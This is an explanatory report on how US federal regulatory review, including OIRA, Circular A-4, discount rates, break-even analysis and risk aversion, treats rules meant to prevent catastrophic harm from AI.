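# How US regulatory review treats catastrophic and uncertain risks from AI

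## Which federal AI measures need a cost-benefit analysis?

Federal agencies write most of the rules that American companies must follow. Congress passes a statute that gives an agency a task, and the agency fills in the details with regulations, also called rules, which have the force of law. In 2025 agencies issued 2,441 regulations while Congress passed 68 laws, according to *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (Dobkin, Vesperoni and colleagues, 2026), a survey from George Washington University.

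Since the early 1980s, presidents have required agencies to weigh the benefits of their larger rules against the costs before issuing them. The Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), a unit of roughly 50 people inside the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), reviews these analyses. OMB also publishes guidance on how to do them, Circular A-4. The Biden administration replaced the 2003 version in 2023, and the Trump administration restored it in 2025.

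US regulatory review counts the harm a rule prevents as its benefit, and counts compliance expenses and delayed or blocked innovation as costs. For a rule on car brakes, an analyst can estimate both the benefit and the costs from accident records and parts prices. For a rule meant to prevent an AI catastrophe, an analyst can estimate the cost of the paperwork, but the benefit depends on a probability that nobody knows. How much this matters depends first on whether the measure needs a cost-benefit analysis, and many federal AI measures do not.

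### From draft to courtroom

The governing document is *Executive Order 12866*, which President Bill Clinton signed in 1993 and every president since has kept. An agency that plans a rule tells OIRA, which decides whether the rule is "significant". If it is, the agency submits the draft and its supporting analysis. OIRA's staff circulate the draft to other agencies and White House offices, meet outside groups that request a meeting, and negotiate changes. This can take up to 120 days. The agency then publishes a proposed rule, collects public comments, revises the text and sends it back to OIRA, which reviews significant rules at both stages, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Federal Rulemaking*. After the final rule is published, a company or state that it harms can sue, which usually happens with large rules.

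OIRA reviews any significant rule. According to the EPA's *Summary of Executive Order 12866*, a rule is significant if it may have an annual effect on the economy of $100 million or more, or materially harm a sector, jobs, the environment or public health. A rule is also significant if it may clash with another agency's work, alter the budgetary effect of federal benefits or loans, or raise novel legal or policy issues. Only a rule with the large economic effect is "economically significant" and needs a full regulatory impact analysis, a written assessment of costs, benefits and alternatives with numbers where possible. Other significant rules need a much shorter assessment. The first federal rule of its kind on advanced AI would very likely count as novel and go to OIRA even if it cost companies only a few million dollars a year, but at that cost it would not need the full analysis.

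The dollar threshold has changed twice. Biden's *Executive Order 14094* (2023) raised it to $200 million, with an adjustment every three years for economic growth. President Trump revoked that order on January 20, 2025, according to Ballotpedia's *Executive Order 14094*. The threshold then returned to $100 million, according to *Chapter 8* of a survey of regulation by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank. Inflation has cut the value of $100 million by more than half since Clinton's 1993 order, so the threshold now covers rules that would have fallen below it then.

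### What it means for benefits to "justify" costs

An agency may issue a rule only after a reasoned determination that its benefits justify its costs. Clark (2025) restated this test in March 2025, as acting head of OIRA, in *Guidance Implementing Section 3 of Executive Order 14192*. President Reagan's 1981 order had required benefits to "outweigh" costs, which suggests comparing two totals. President Clinton's order, which uses "justify" instead, requires a judgment, and its definition of costs and benefits includes those that are "difficult to quantify, but nevertheless essential to consider".

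An agency can adopt a rule with $80 million in quantified costs and no quantified benefits, provided it explains what the public gets and why that is worth $80 million. It can add a break-even analysis, which calculates how large the unknown benefit would have to be to equal the costs. This is the main route through review for measures against AI catastrophe. However, the order doesn't specify how much weight officials should give a benefit without a dollar value, and a sceptical reviewer can read the same description of the danger and decide it justifies very little.

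### What escapes the requirement

Much of federal AI policy has never taken the form of an agency rule. The main things outside the requirement are:

- Acts of Congress and presidential orders. Executive Order 12866 binds agencies, and the president is not one. Executive Order 14110, the main federal AI order of 2023, therefore needed no analysis, although significant rules that agencies wrote to carry it out did.
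- Voluntary frameworks and technical standards, which lack the force of law. Guidance documents are a grey area, because OIRA does review some that have large economic effects.
- Contracts, enforcement cases and agreements with a single company, none of which is a rule of general application.
- Rules on military and foreign affairs functions. This exemption has its own exception for procurement and for trade in non-defense goods, so a control on exports of commercial AI chips does not escape on this ground alone.

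Independent agencies were another large exemption from OIRA review until 2025. These are bodies such as the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), whose leaders Congress had protected from dismissal at will. Clinton's order excluded them from review, in wording that ACUS's *Executive Order 12866* (2018) reproduces. In February 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14215, which changed the definition of "agency" to include them, except for the Federal Reserve's monetary policy (Federal Register, 2025). Agencies had to start by April 21, 2025 to ask OIRA to decide which of their rules were significant, according to the law firm Orrick's *OMB issues guidance for implementing executive order on agency accountability* (2025).

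That remains the position, so an FTC rule on AI now faces the same review as one from the Commerce Department. The Supreme Court has since strengthened the president's control over independent agencies. In June 2026 it ruled 6–3 that President Trump had lawfully fired an FTC commissioner without cause, overturning a 1935 precedent, as NPR's *Supreme Court cements Trump's power over agencies long considered independent* (2026) reported. The case concerned dismissal, not the review of rules, but a commissioner who can be fired at any time is poorly placed to withhold a draft rule from OIRA.

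### When the analysis is thin

Many analyses fall well short of the guidance. Robinson (2025), in *Guidance Is Not Enough*, cited OMB's annual reports to Congress, which show that many major rules lack reasonably complete estimates of benefits and costs, and that some have no figure for benefits at all. Robinson, who has worked on such assessments for over 40 years, said the cause was unclear. Agencies may lack data or time, disagree with the requirements, or fear that an honest analysis would undermine a policy the administration wants.

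Caroline Cecot and Robert Hahn found in 2020 that 37 of 167 economically significant rules from 2015 to 2018, or 22%, quantified at least some costs and at least some benefits. A rule needed only one figure for each to count. An AI rule that described the danger well but gave no dollar value for preventing it would not be unusual.

OIRA seldom blocks a rule outright. Susan Dudley, who ran the office under President George W. Bush, reported in 2022 that agencies withdrew about 6% of the rules they submitted and that OIRA formally returned less than 1%. OIRA explains each return in a public letter. It sent 14 of these letters in 2001, when a new administrator wanted to stress the importance of analysis, then four in 2002 and no more than two in any later year of Bush's presidency.

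The 6% is higher than the share of rules that fail on economics, because agencies also withdraw rules for political and legal reasons. It is too low as a measure of OIRA's influence, because staff settle most disputes by changing the draft, and an agency that expects trouble can weaken a rule before anyone at OIRA sees it. Nobody has a good count of either kind of change. It does seem clear that a president who wants a rule gets it. Bridget Dooling, who has worked at OIRA, wrote in 2021 that staff call it "getting rolled" when political judgment overrides their objections.

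Economic analysis now matters even less for repeals. In an October 2025 memorandum, Clark encouraged agencies to justify repeals with legal argument instead of regulatory impact analysis, as Dobkin and colleagues describe. The memorandum also cut the maximum review time from 120 days to 28 for deregulatory actions backed by a factual record, and to 14 for repeals of rules that an agency considers unlawful on their face. Dudley warned that this would reduce "analytical rigor". Agencies can therefore repeal an AI rule with less economic analysis and a shorter review than they would need to issue one.

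### What judges ask for

Executive Order 12866 gives nobody a right to sue, so a challenger has to rely on a statute. This can be the one under which the agency acted or the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946, which requires courts to set aside decisions that are "arbitrary" or "capricious". Under that standard, a judge checks whether the agency examined the relevant data and gave a reason connecting the data to its choice, even if reasonable people could disagree with that reason.

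The most useful precedent for a rule whose benefit cannot be measured comes from finance. In 2012 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) required mutual funds that trade more than a limited amount of derivatives to register and report to it. Regulators had no reliable information on how such funds used derivatives, and the agency hoped the data would help reveal a build-up of risk like the one before the crash of 2008. Two business groups, the Investment Company Institute and the Chamber of Commerce, sued, arguing in part that the CFTC had not precisely quantified how much the data would help prevent future crises.

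The challengers lost in *Investment Company Institute v. Commodity Futures Trading Commission*, where Sentelle (2013) wrote for the federal appeals court in Washington that "the law does not require agencies to measure the immeasurable". The court accepted the CFTC's discussion of the benefit in words. The challengers also objected that the agency had not gathered more market data before acting. Sentelle called this a catch-22, because they were attacking the agency's method of obtaining the data on the ground that it did not yet have them.

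The CFTC's rule closely resembles one that makes AI developers report on their models, but the ruling has limits. The statute only required the CFTC to "consider" and "evaluate" costs and benefits in light of five listed factors. Sentelle noted that Congress says so when it wants rigorous quantitative analysis, and under a statute that required it, the same discussion in words might fail. The CFTC had also examined existing regulation. In 2010 and 2011, the same court threw out two SEC rules because the SEC had not properly examined what existing law already achieved, and Sentelle distinguished those cases on this point. An AI agency that ignored existing reporting duties could not rely on the 2013 ruling. The decision also does not bind appeals courts in other parts of the country.

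Cass Sunstein, a law professor and former head of OIRA, argued in 2018 that the principle applies more broadly. He reasoned that if it holds under a statute that expressly requires an agency to consider costs and benefits, it must also hold under the general ban on arbitrary decisions. He imagined a $600 million rule that lowers the risk of a financial crisis by some unquantifiable amount. He thought the agency would do well to offer a break-even analysis, but that a court should not require one. No court has tested his reading on a rule about AI.

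Such a rule is probably more vulnerable to a challenge over the agency's statutory authority than to one over its economics. In 2024 the Supreme Court ended Chevron deference, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. Early results show the government winning about 50% of disputes over what a statute means, down from about 70% before, according to Dobkin and colleagues. Most statutes that an agency could use for AI predate the technology, so a challenger may not need to dispute the economics.

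### Ten repeals for every new rule

*Executive Order 14192* (Trump, 2025), issued on January 31, 2025, separately requires an agency that proposes or issues a new regulation to identify at least ten existing ones for repeal and to offset the new costs with savings from repeals. For fiscal year 2025, the total cost of each agency's new rules, net of repeals, had to be "significantly less than zero". From fiscal year 2026, the director of OMB sets each agency an annual limit on that net cost, which may be negative. The agency may not exceed the limit unless a law requires the rule or the director approves in writing.

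A cap of this kind counts a rule's costs but not its benefits, unlike the older test of net benefits. Suppose a security rule for AI developers costs $150 million and prevents $1 billion of damage. The rule passes the older test because its net benefit is $850 million. Under the cap, the $1 billion does not count, and the agency has to find ten repeals that save at least $150 million. If the rule is already in force and an agency repeals it, the public is $850 million worse off, but the agency earns a $150 million credit that it may bank for later years. Clark was explicit that the older test still applies to both decisions, so in principle the agency should reject the repeal, but the credit gives it a reason to go ahead. The older test requires that benefits "justify" costs, so a rule can pass because of a benefit that has no dollar value, but such a benefit does not increase the agency's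 cost allowance under the cap.

No exemption mentions AI. The order exempts regulations "issued with respect to" a national security function, which sounds broad enough to cover many AI measures, but OMB's guidance narrows the exemption considerably. The agency must show in its cost-benefit analysis that better security is the rule's primary direct benefit. For binding rules, OIRA and the agency must also agree that there is "good cause" to skip public notice and comment. A proposal that goes out for ordinary public comment, as the Commerce Department's AI reporting rule did in 2024, would have difficulty meeting that second condition.

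The other exceptions to the offset requirement are limited. An emergency or a deadline set by Congress or a court usually only postpones the offsets. A rule with trivial costs may qualify for a waiver; Clark gave the example of a rule costing $50,000 in total. Rules that OIRA does not class as significant need no offset. The order also tells the OMB director to exempt any rule if the White House chief of staff requests it.

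It is uncertain how much the cap constrains agencies. During his first term, President Trump imposed a milder version that required two repeals for each new rule. For a 2021 report, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive branch for Congress, asked five agencies about it. Three had not needed to postpone any planned rule, and officials thought that eight of the nine repeals and other deregulatory actions in the sample would probably have happened anyway. The Coast Guard, however, had given 13 projects lower priority. Ten repeals are harder to find than two, and an agency new to AI may have few old rules of its own to repeal, though it can use repeals from elsewhere in its department or ask OMB to transfer some from another agency.

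## How much does harm decades away count?

An agency that can put a dollar value on a future harm does not count that value in full. It first discounts the value, which means reducing it by a fixed percentage for each year that passes before the harm occurs. The formula is:

PV = L/(1+r)^t

Here L is the loss, t is the number of years until it happens, r is the discount rate, and PV is the present value, the amount that goes into the analysis. At a rate of 3%, a $100 loss counts as $97.09 if it is one year away and $94.26 if it is two years away. Agencies discount costs the same way.

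OMB's *Circular No. A-4* (2023) gives two main reasons for counting future harm less than present harm. People may prefer to have things sooner, and an extra dollar is worth less to someone richer. Consumption has grown for most of US history, so people in the future will probably be richer. The second reason is weak for a catastrophe, because a bad enough one would leave them poorer than people today.

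### What each rate does to a loss

The 2003 version of Circular A-4 asks agencies for two sets of results, one at a discount rate of 3% and one at 7%. The 3% rate approximates what savers earned on government bonds after inflation, and the 7% rate approximates the average pre-tax return on private capital. The 2023 version replaced both with a default of 2%. The table shows what some large losses are worth today at each rate.

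| Loss | At 7% | At 3% | At a constant 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion in 10 years | $508 billion | $744 billion | $820 billion |
| $1 trillion in 50 years | $34 billion | $228 billion | $372 billion |
| $1 trillion in 100 years | $1.2 billion | $52 billion | $138 billion |
| $100 billion every year forever, starting in 10 years | $777 billion | $2.6 trillion | $4.2 trillion |

Discounting a harm 100 years away at 2% instead of 7% makes its present value about 120 times larger. For a harm 10 years away, the same change makes it 1.6 times larger, and using 2% instead of 3% raises it by only about 10%. The discount rate therefore matters greatly for harm to people who are not yet born, but rather little for an AI catastrophe that an analyst expects within a decade. Disagreement about the probability of such a catastrophe matters far more. Two analysts who put it at 1% and 0.01% differ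 by a factor of 100 before discounting.

The discount rate can still matter for a near-term AI catastrophe if the analyst counts its lasting effects. A catastrophe could come soon and do damage that never ends, and then most of the loss falls in later decades. In the last row of the table, which shows this case, the present value at 7% is less than a fifth of the value at 2%.

### How OMB arrived at 2%

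OMB wanted to estimate the rate at which society is willing to trade consumption now for consumption later. It used the return on 10-year Treasury securities, because that is roughly what people can earn on savings without risk. For 2003 to 2022, it used the yield on inflation-protected securities. For 1993 to 2002, when these were not available, it used the yield on ordinary Treasury notes and subtracted the rise in the consumer price index. The average over the 30 years was 1.7%.

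OMB then added 0.3 percentage points to switch its measure of inflation from the consumer price index to the personal consumption expenditures index. The second index tends to rise more slowly, so the same bond yield is worth more after inflation. *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* (Febrizio, Hay and Xie, 2025) points out that the April 2023 draft left out this step and proposed 1.7%. OMB planned to repeat the calculation every three years, starting in 2026.

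The 3% rate in the 2003 version came from a similar calculation on older data, so much of the drop from 3% to 2% reflects lower bond yields rather than a new view of what the future is worth. In *Valuing the Future* (2024), White House economists argued that agencies' rates had for years been high compared with recent data, and that agencies had therefore undervalued rules with long-term benefits in areas such as climate, transportation and health.

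OMB objected to the 7% discount rate because it was based on the return on private capital, which includes taxes, compensation for risk, profits from market power, and profits from harm that a company doesn't pay for. OMB did not think these should affect how society values the future. The law firm Bergeson & Campbell summarised the move away from 7% as a response to advances in the economics literature.

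OMB accepted that a dollar taken from investment can cost society more than a dollar taken from consumption, because the investment would have paid a return. It asked agencies to account for this by adjusting the dollar amounts before discounting them. When a rule substantially affects investment, the agency tests how the results change if it multiplies the costs or benefits that fall on investment by a "shadow price" between 1.0 and 1.2.

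In OMB's example, a rule costs $100 million in its first year and brings benefits of $50 million a year for five years. At a 2% discount rate, its net benefits are $137.6 million before any adjustment for effects on investment. They fall to $118.0 million if all the costs come out of investment, and rise to $184.8 million if all the benefits go to investment. The adjustment changes a cost or benefit by at most 20%, however far away it is, whereas a 7% discount rate reduces it more with every year of delay.

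### Why the rate falls in the long run

The economist Martin Weitzman showed in 1998 that uncertainty about interest rates a century from now is itself a reason to use a lower discount rate for the distant future.

Suppose the right discount rate is equally likely to be 1% or 3%. A $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth $370 billion today at 1% and $52 billion at 3%. The average of those values is $211 billion, the same as at a constant rate of about 1.6%. Discounting at the average rate of 2% gives only $138 billion. The equivalent constant rate falls as the period lengthens, to about 1.3% over 200 years, because the value at 3% shrinks to almost nothing and the value at 1% makes up most of the average. Over 10 years, averaging the values gives $825 billion, close to the $820 billion at 2%.

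OMB (2023) applied this idea in an appendix to the 2023 version. It simulated 100,000 possible paths for future interest rates, averaged the resulting discount factors, and calculated the yearly rates that would produce those averages. The rate is 2.0% through 2079 and 1.9% from 2080 to 2094, then falls in steps of 0.1 percentage points to 1.1% for 2164 to 2172.

The declining discount rate makes only a modest difference over a century. For an analyst at the end of 2023, a $1 trillion loss in 2123 was worth about $152 billion on this schedule, compared with $138 billion at a constant 2%. The gap is wider for later losses. The same loss in 2172 was worth about $80 billion on the schedule and $52 billion at a constant 2%.

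OMB also gave an ethical reason for lower long-run discount rates: future people cannot take part in decisions that affect them. Some philosophers think it is wrong to give the well-being of future generations any less weight than our own. OMB pointed out that someone who agrees can still discount future dollars if they expect future generations to be richer.

### Which years and which people count

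A low discount rate does little if the analysis stops after 20 years. In the 2023 version, OMB told agencies to continue until they had covered all the important effects, as far as feasible. They were not to stop just before a change that could reverse the sign of net benefits, or shorten the period merely because later effects were harder to estimate. If a harm was getting worse, agencies had to compare the rule with a future in which the harm kept getting worse. That comparison would suit a rule on AI, since a forecast based on today's models would soon be out of date.

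The 2003 version also asks for a period long enough to cover all the important effects. The 2023 version added a footnote on rules that might prevent a catastrophe. OMB wrote that for such rules "it may be appropriate" to consider long-run effects on others, including future generations, as well as the effects on the people hit first.

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), a research organisation, welcomed this footnote in its comments on the draft. It also asked OMB to set a minimum period for every analysis, make clear that catastrophes count even when they are very unlikely, and require agencies to consider long-run effects. The final version sets no minimum period and does not require agencies to follow the footnote.

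OMB also made it easier to count harm outside the United States. Both versions focus on American citizens and residents, and the 2003 version has agencies report effects abroad separately. The 2023 version let an agency include effects on foreigners living abroad in its main analysis in certain cases, such as when those effects were a useful stand-in for effects on Americans that were hard to estimate, or when counting global effects might persuade other countries to regulate too. The agency generally still had to show the effects on Americans separately, unless it could not reasonably do so. OMB's example was greenhouse gases. An agency could have made a similar argument about AI, because a dangerous model built abroad can harm Americans.

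Whether an agency counts deaths abroad could matter more for AI than the discount rate. About 4% of the world's population lives in the United States, so if a global catastrophe killed people at the same rate everywhere, an agency that counted only American deaths would leave out about 96% of them. The effect on the dollar total would depend on how the agency values lives abroad.

OMB had asked nine academics to review the draft, and they disagreed on this point. One of them, the economist Glenn Blomquist, later collected the main comments in *What OIRA Peer Reviewers Advised Regarding Notable Proposed Updates to Circular A-4* (2025). In the reviews he quotes, Kip Viscusi of Vanderbilt University wanted the main analysis to cover benefits to the United States, because US policy should reflect the preferences of its citizens. Kenneth Gillingham of Yale replied, in effect, that a purely domestic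 figure can mislead even about American interests, since it ignores how other countries respond. William Pizer of Duke accepted a global analysis in some cases, but wanted foreign harm valued at what the people affected would pay to avoid it, which would give lower figures for poorer countries. OMB kept the wider allowance.

### The reviewers' case against a single low rate

The reviewers were closer to agreement on the discount rate. Almost all of them thought the draft's 1.7% was too low or too precise. Viscusi called it "more fine-tuning than is warranted" and suggested 2%, with a second set of results at 3%. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, thought a single rate would convey false certainty. He wanted to keep 3% among the recommended rates so that readers could compare new analyses with old ones. Blomquist wanted a default at least twice as high as 1.7%,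 partly because many people face much higher interest rates than the government does.

Joseph Aldy of Harvard was more favourable. In *Individual Peer Reviewer Comments on Proposed OMB Circular No. A-4* (Aldy, Blomquist and colleagues, 2023), he called a lower discount rate reasonable given the fall in market rates, but he worried that using one rate instead of several would hide how uncertain the right rate is.

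Blomquist reads the nine reviews as a near consensus on a central rate of about 3%, but the passages he quotes show weaker agreement. He, Pizer, Joseph Cordes and Scott Farrow proposed a central rate of 3% or more, Gillingham and Viscusi proposed 2%, and Christina Romer proposed a range from 2% to 3%. Aldy named no figure in his review. The reviewers agreed much more clearly that agencies should show results at more than one rate.

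OMB moved part of the way toward the reviewers' position. Its final default discount rate was 2.0%, within the range several of them had suggested, although OMB reached it by changing the inflation index rather than by rounding. It kept a single default for the first 30 years, for "simplicity, transparency, and tractability". It also told agencies to publish their undiscounted costs and benefits for each year, which Romer had called essential, so anyone who preferred 3% could redo the calculation.

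Part of the remaining disagreement was about risk. Pizer's 3% was a 2% rate plus about one point for risk, and OMB used a similar rate, 3.1%, for federal spending programs in a companion document, Circular A-94. OMB declined to recommend such a rate for regulations because many of them, such as those that prepare for pandemics, are most valuable when everything else is going badly. For those rules, adjusting for risk has the same effect as lowering the discount rate.

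A rule to prevent an AI catastrophe looks similar, since its benefits would come when a disaster would otherwise happen. But the similarity is less certain than it seems, because the danger may be greatest when AI is also making the economy grow quickly.

In comments posted by the Society for Benefit-Cost Analysis, Viscusi also warned that courts could overturn an agency's analysis over its choice of discount rate, and that citing OMB's guidance would not be enough without strong economic evidence. He expected agencies that used a different rate for the distant future to be especially vulnerable.

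### The case for a zero rate

LawAI wanted OMB to go further toward low discount rates. The summary of its comment recommends a zero rate for irreversible effects, though the body more cautiously asks for "further discussion" of the idea. LawAI argues that discounting assumes a resource is worth more today because its owner can invest it and have more later. Nobody can reinvest an extinct species or an exhausted mineral, so in LawAI's view the value of such resources should stay the same over time.

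At a zero discount rate, a $1 trillion loss counts as $1 trillion whether it happens in 10 years or 1,000. But a small permanent loss then has no upper limit. A loss of $1 million a year forever has a present value of $50 million at a 2% rate, while at a zero rate preventing it would justify any cost. An agency would need some other way to decide how much to spend. OMB did not adopt a zero rate, and the lowest rate on its published schedule is 1.1%.

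LawAI also praised the British government's approach, which includes the risk of catastrophe when setting the discount rate. In one respect this works against LawAI's aim, because the British method adds the yearly chance of a disaster that would wipe out a policy's returns to the rate, so a higher chance of disaster makes distant benefits count for less. That adjustment makes less sense for a rule meant to prevent the disaster than for a bridge, which is useless if nobody survives to use it.

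### The return to the 2003 version

OMB issued the 2023 version on November 9, 2023. It applied to proposed rules that agencies sent to OIRA from March 1, 2024, and to all other final rules from January 1, 2025. The Commerce Department published its proposed AI reporting rule in September 2024, while the 2023 version was in effect.

Dudley, the former head of OIRA, had warned that guidance which seemed to favour one administration's policies would not last. Dudley (2025) writes in *Ensuring Durability and Objectivity in Regulatory Analysis* that the final version was largely unchanged from the draft and did not answer her objections. OMB did make a small change to the discount rate. Her warning proved correct within 15 months.

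On January 31, 2025, in the same order that created the ten-for-one rule, Trump told the OMB director to revoke the 2023 version of Circular A-4, with its appendices, and reinstate the 2003 version. OMB's list of memoranda dates the revocation to February 12. By then, the 2023 version had covered new proposals for less than a year and other final rules for six weeks. Both Dudley and Febrizio et al. also date the revocation to February, but *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship* (Cordes 2026) gives January.

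As of July 2026, the same list showed no later memorandum on Circular A-4. OMB (2026) published new discount rates in March, but they are for Circular A-94 and do not apply to regulatory analysis.

Agencies are therefore back to reporting results at 3% and 7%. The 2003 version says that comparing costs and benefits across generations raises special ethical questions. If a rule has important effects on future generations, an agency may add a calculation at a lower positive rate. At 1%, a $1 trillion loss in 100 years is worth $370 billion, which is more than the 2023 default would have given. But this figure would be optional, and it would appear beside the standard figures of $52 billion at 3% and $1.2 billion at 7%.

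The revocation made much less difference for a $1 trillion AI catastrophe 10 years away. The value of preventing it is 9% lower at a 3% discount rate than at the 2% default, and 38% lower at 7%.

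## What should an agency do when nobody knows the probability?

The present values above all assume that the loss will happen. To calculate the benefit of preventing an AI catastrophe, an agency must also multiply the loss by how much the rule reduces its probability. Nobody knows how large that reduction would be. Economists call this deep uncertainty, meaning that no one can assign a probability with confidence.

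The agency can report a range of results, describe the benefit in words, calculate how much risk the rule would have to remove to justify its cost, or give extra weight to very large losses. Both versions of Circular A-4 allowed the first three, with some differences in wording. The 2023 version made a much larger change to the treatment of very large losses, but its revocation reversed that change.

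### Ranges and probability distributions

The 2003 version of OMB's Circular A-4 tells agencies to present a formal probability analysis for any rule with effects of $1 billion a year or more. For smaller rules, they can test how the result changes when they vary an assumption. Where the science is too uncertain for probabilities, they can present separate scenarios without saying how likely each one is. OMB kept this approach in 2023 but asked for the formal analysis only "when feasible and appropriate". Dudley counted more than 70 such qualifiers in the 2023 draft and fewer than 10 in the 2003 version.

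Both versions also suggest asking experts for their estimates. *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, by Shulman and Thornley, collects several for AI. The philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI at 10% over a century. Joseph Carlsmith, another philosopher, put it above 10% by 2070. In a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, the median answer was a 5% chance of human extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment. Shulman and Thornley acknowledge that answers to an earlier survey of this kind changed implausibly with small changes in wording.

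An agency that used such figures would still have to combine them. Suppose one expert puts the yearly chance of a $1 trillion loss at 1 in 100, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and a rule would remove a tenth of the risk. The simple average of the two estimates is about 1 in 200, which makes the rule worth $500 million a year. The geometric mean, which averages the orders of magnitude, is about 1 in 3,200, which makes the rule worth $32 million a year. The choice of averaging method could decide whether the rule passes. Presenting the two estimates as separate scenarios avoids that choice, but the benefit then ranges from $1 million to $1 billion a year, which is too wide a range to help an official much.

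### Benefits described in words

Under both versions of Circular A-4, an agency that can't quantify an important effect should describe the effect's nature, timing and likelihood, and list such effects in a table that highlights the most important ones. In 2023, OMB also asked agencies to place the table prominently and suggested that they outline what data they would need to quantify the effects. It warned them not to leave out an effect "simply because its estimation is highly uncertain". The 2003 version has no equally direct warning.

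Courts have accepted benefits described in words, but OIRA's review can give them less weight than measured benefits. *OMB Finalizes Changes to Regulatory Decision-Making*, by the advocacy group Center for Effective Government, describes an example from 2001, when the EPA sent OIRA a rule on power plant cooling systems, which kill fish. The EPA's dollar estimate covered only fish with commercial value, less than 20% of those killed, so the agency relied on benefits outside the estimate to argue for a fairly strict standard. According to the group, OIRA made the EPA adopt a weaker option because that option had higher measured net benefits.

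Agencies can also cite uncertainty to stop reporting a dollar value. In a January 2026 rule on gas turbines, the EPA stopped putting a dollar value on the health benefits of reducing fine particles and ozone, arguing that its earlier figures had given the public a false sense of precision. It still estimated the change in emissions. An agency that finds decades of research on the health effects of fine particles too uncertain to support a dollar value would have much more reason to reject one for preventing an AI catastrophe.

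### Break-even analysis

Break-even analysis lets an agency use the numbers it has without guessing the missing one. If a rule costs C and the catastrophe would cause a loss of L, the rule pays for itself when it cuts the probability by at least:

p* = C/L

To break even, a rule that costs $1 billion a year must cut the yearly probability of a $1 trillion loss by 1 in 1,000, for example from 3 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000. If the probability was only 1 in 10,000 to begin with, even eliminating it would not cover the rule's cost unless the rule had other benefits.

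The agency can show this with two unknowns at once. The table gives the share of the risk the $1 billion rule would have to remove, depending on how likely the catastrophe is without the rule.

| Yearly probability without the rule | Share to remove, $1 trillion loss | Share to remove, $10 trillion loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | Impossible | 100% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100% | 10% |
| 1 in 100 | 10% | 1% |
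| 1 in 10 | 1% | 0.1% |

If some of a rule's benefits can be given a dollar value, the rest can be smaller and still justify its cost. In an example from the 2023 version, a pollution rule costs $200 million a year and prevents deaths, a benefit valued at $190 million, so its other benefits need to be worth only $10 million. If the $1 billion AI rule also prevented $900 million a year in ordinary fraud and hacking, it would need to cut the probability of catastrophe by only 1 in 10,000.

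OMB's April 2023 draft applied break-even analysis to catastrophes. In its example, an agency can estimate the damage from a catastrophic event but not how much a rule would reduce the event's probability, so it calculates how large the reduction must be for the rule to have positive net benefits. The final version keeps this passage with one word changed. *U.S. Regulatory Updates to Benefit-Cost Analysis* (2023), a guide for people planning to comment on the draft, quotes the passage. It expects reviewers to find estimates of man-made catastrophic risks too speculative, and presents break-even analysis as a way around that problem.

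The revocation removed the example, but agencies can still use break-even analysis. Under the 2003 version, they "should" carry one out if unquantified benefits or costs are likely to be important. The 2023 version made it optional.

Break-even analysis shows how much a rule must reduce risk to justify its costs, but not whether the rule would do so. Two officials can both accept the figure of 1 in 1,000 and still disagree about whether making companies report their safety tests would prevent anything. Sunstein argued in 2014 that the method is most helpful when an agency can put at least a lower or upper bound on the missing number. The Department of Homeland Security has used it for rules against terrorism, where analysts can study past attacks and foiled plots. For AI, an agency could look for evidence on the steps that lead to a disaster, such as how often a required test finds a dangerous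 ability that the developer had missed. That would be weaker evidence than a record of disasters, but better than an unexplained judgment that the required reduction seems small.

An October 2025 report by RAND, a research organisation, applies this kind of reasoning to AI. It explores what would have to be true for the benefits of preventing, mitigating and responding to AI risks to justify the costs.

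### The benefits a rule delays

The cost C includes paperwork and whatever the public loses while a rule delays a useful AI system, possibly including medical treatments that save lives. Both versions of Circular A-4 tell agencies to consider such costs. OMB gives the example of a permit requirement that keeps factories from switching to new products and methods, and acknowledges that the cost to innovation may be substantial but hard to measure. If an agency can't quantify an important cost, the 2023 version told it to say who bears the cost and how.

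Even a short delay in AI's benefits can cost more than compliance. Suppose AI would add $300 billion a year to the US economy, about 1% of GDP, and the $1 billion rule postpones this by one month. The delay costs $25 billion, bringing the total cost that year to $26 billion. To break even, the rule now has to cut the probability of a $1 trillion loss that year by 26 in 1,000, instead of 1 in 1,000.

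An opponent of the rule can also run the break-even calculation in the other direction and ask how much lost innovation would cancel the rule's benefits. A delay of a few days may be enough, and the agency can't easily prove that its rule won't cause one. The design of the rule therefore matters, because a duty to report on a model after training need not delay anything, while a licence that a company must obtain before release almost certainly would.

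### Giving extra weight to very large losses

Break-even analysis in this simple form treats a 1% chance of losing $1 trillion as equal to a certain loss of $10 billion. This assumption is called risk neutrality. Under the 2003 version, agencies should generally make it, but they may depart from it if they explain why.

Most people are risk averse about large losses, which is why they buy insurance that costs more than it pays out on average. In 2023, OMB stopped treating risk neutrality as the default and told agencies to account for risk aversion where it matters and is practical to include. An agency that assumed risk neutrality even though people could not fully insure themselves had to explain that choice. OMB accepted that risk aversion makes little difference to most rules, because they affect each person only slightly.

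The 2023 version measures risk aversion with a certainty equivalent, the sure outcome that a person would value as much as a given gamble. The draft had already dropped the old default, and the final version added a formula, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A4* (2023). If a catastrophe with probability p would leave people with a share α of their consumption, the certainty equivalent, as a share of normal consumption, is:

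CE = [p × α^(1−ε) + (1−p)]^(1/(1−ε))

Here ε is the elasticity of marginal utility, which measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as a person gets richer. OMB's default is 1.4, so an extra dollar is worth about 1.4% less to someone whose income is 1% higher.

Take a 1% chance of losing half of consumption. With α at 0.5 and ε at 1.4, the term in square brackets is 1.0032, and raising it to the power of −2.5 gives 0.992. A person would accept a sure 99.2% of normal consumption instead of the gamble, so avoiding the risk is worth 0.8% of consumption. The expected loss is only 0.5%. The gap widens quickly for larger losses:

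| Size of loss, at a 1% chance | Expected loss | Value of avoiding the risk |
|---|---|---|
| 50% of consumption | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 90% | 0.9% | 3.7% |
| 99% | 0.99% | 12% |
| 99.9% | 0.999% | 29% |

The results also depend heavily on ε. For the 90% loss, avoiding the risk is worth 2.3% of consumption if ε is 1 and 8.3% if ε is 2. OMB noted that estimates of risk aversion vary and that other values might suit other rules.

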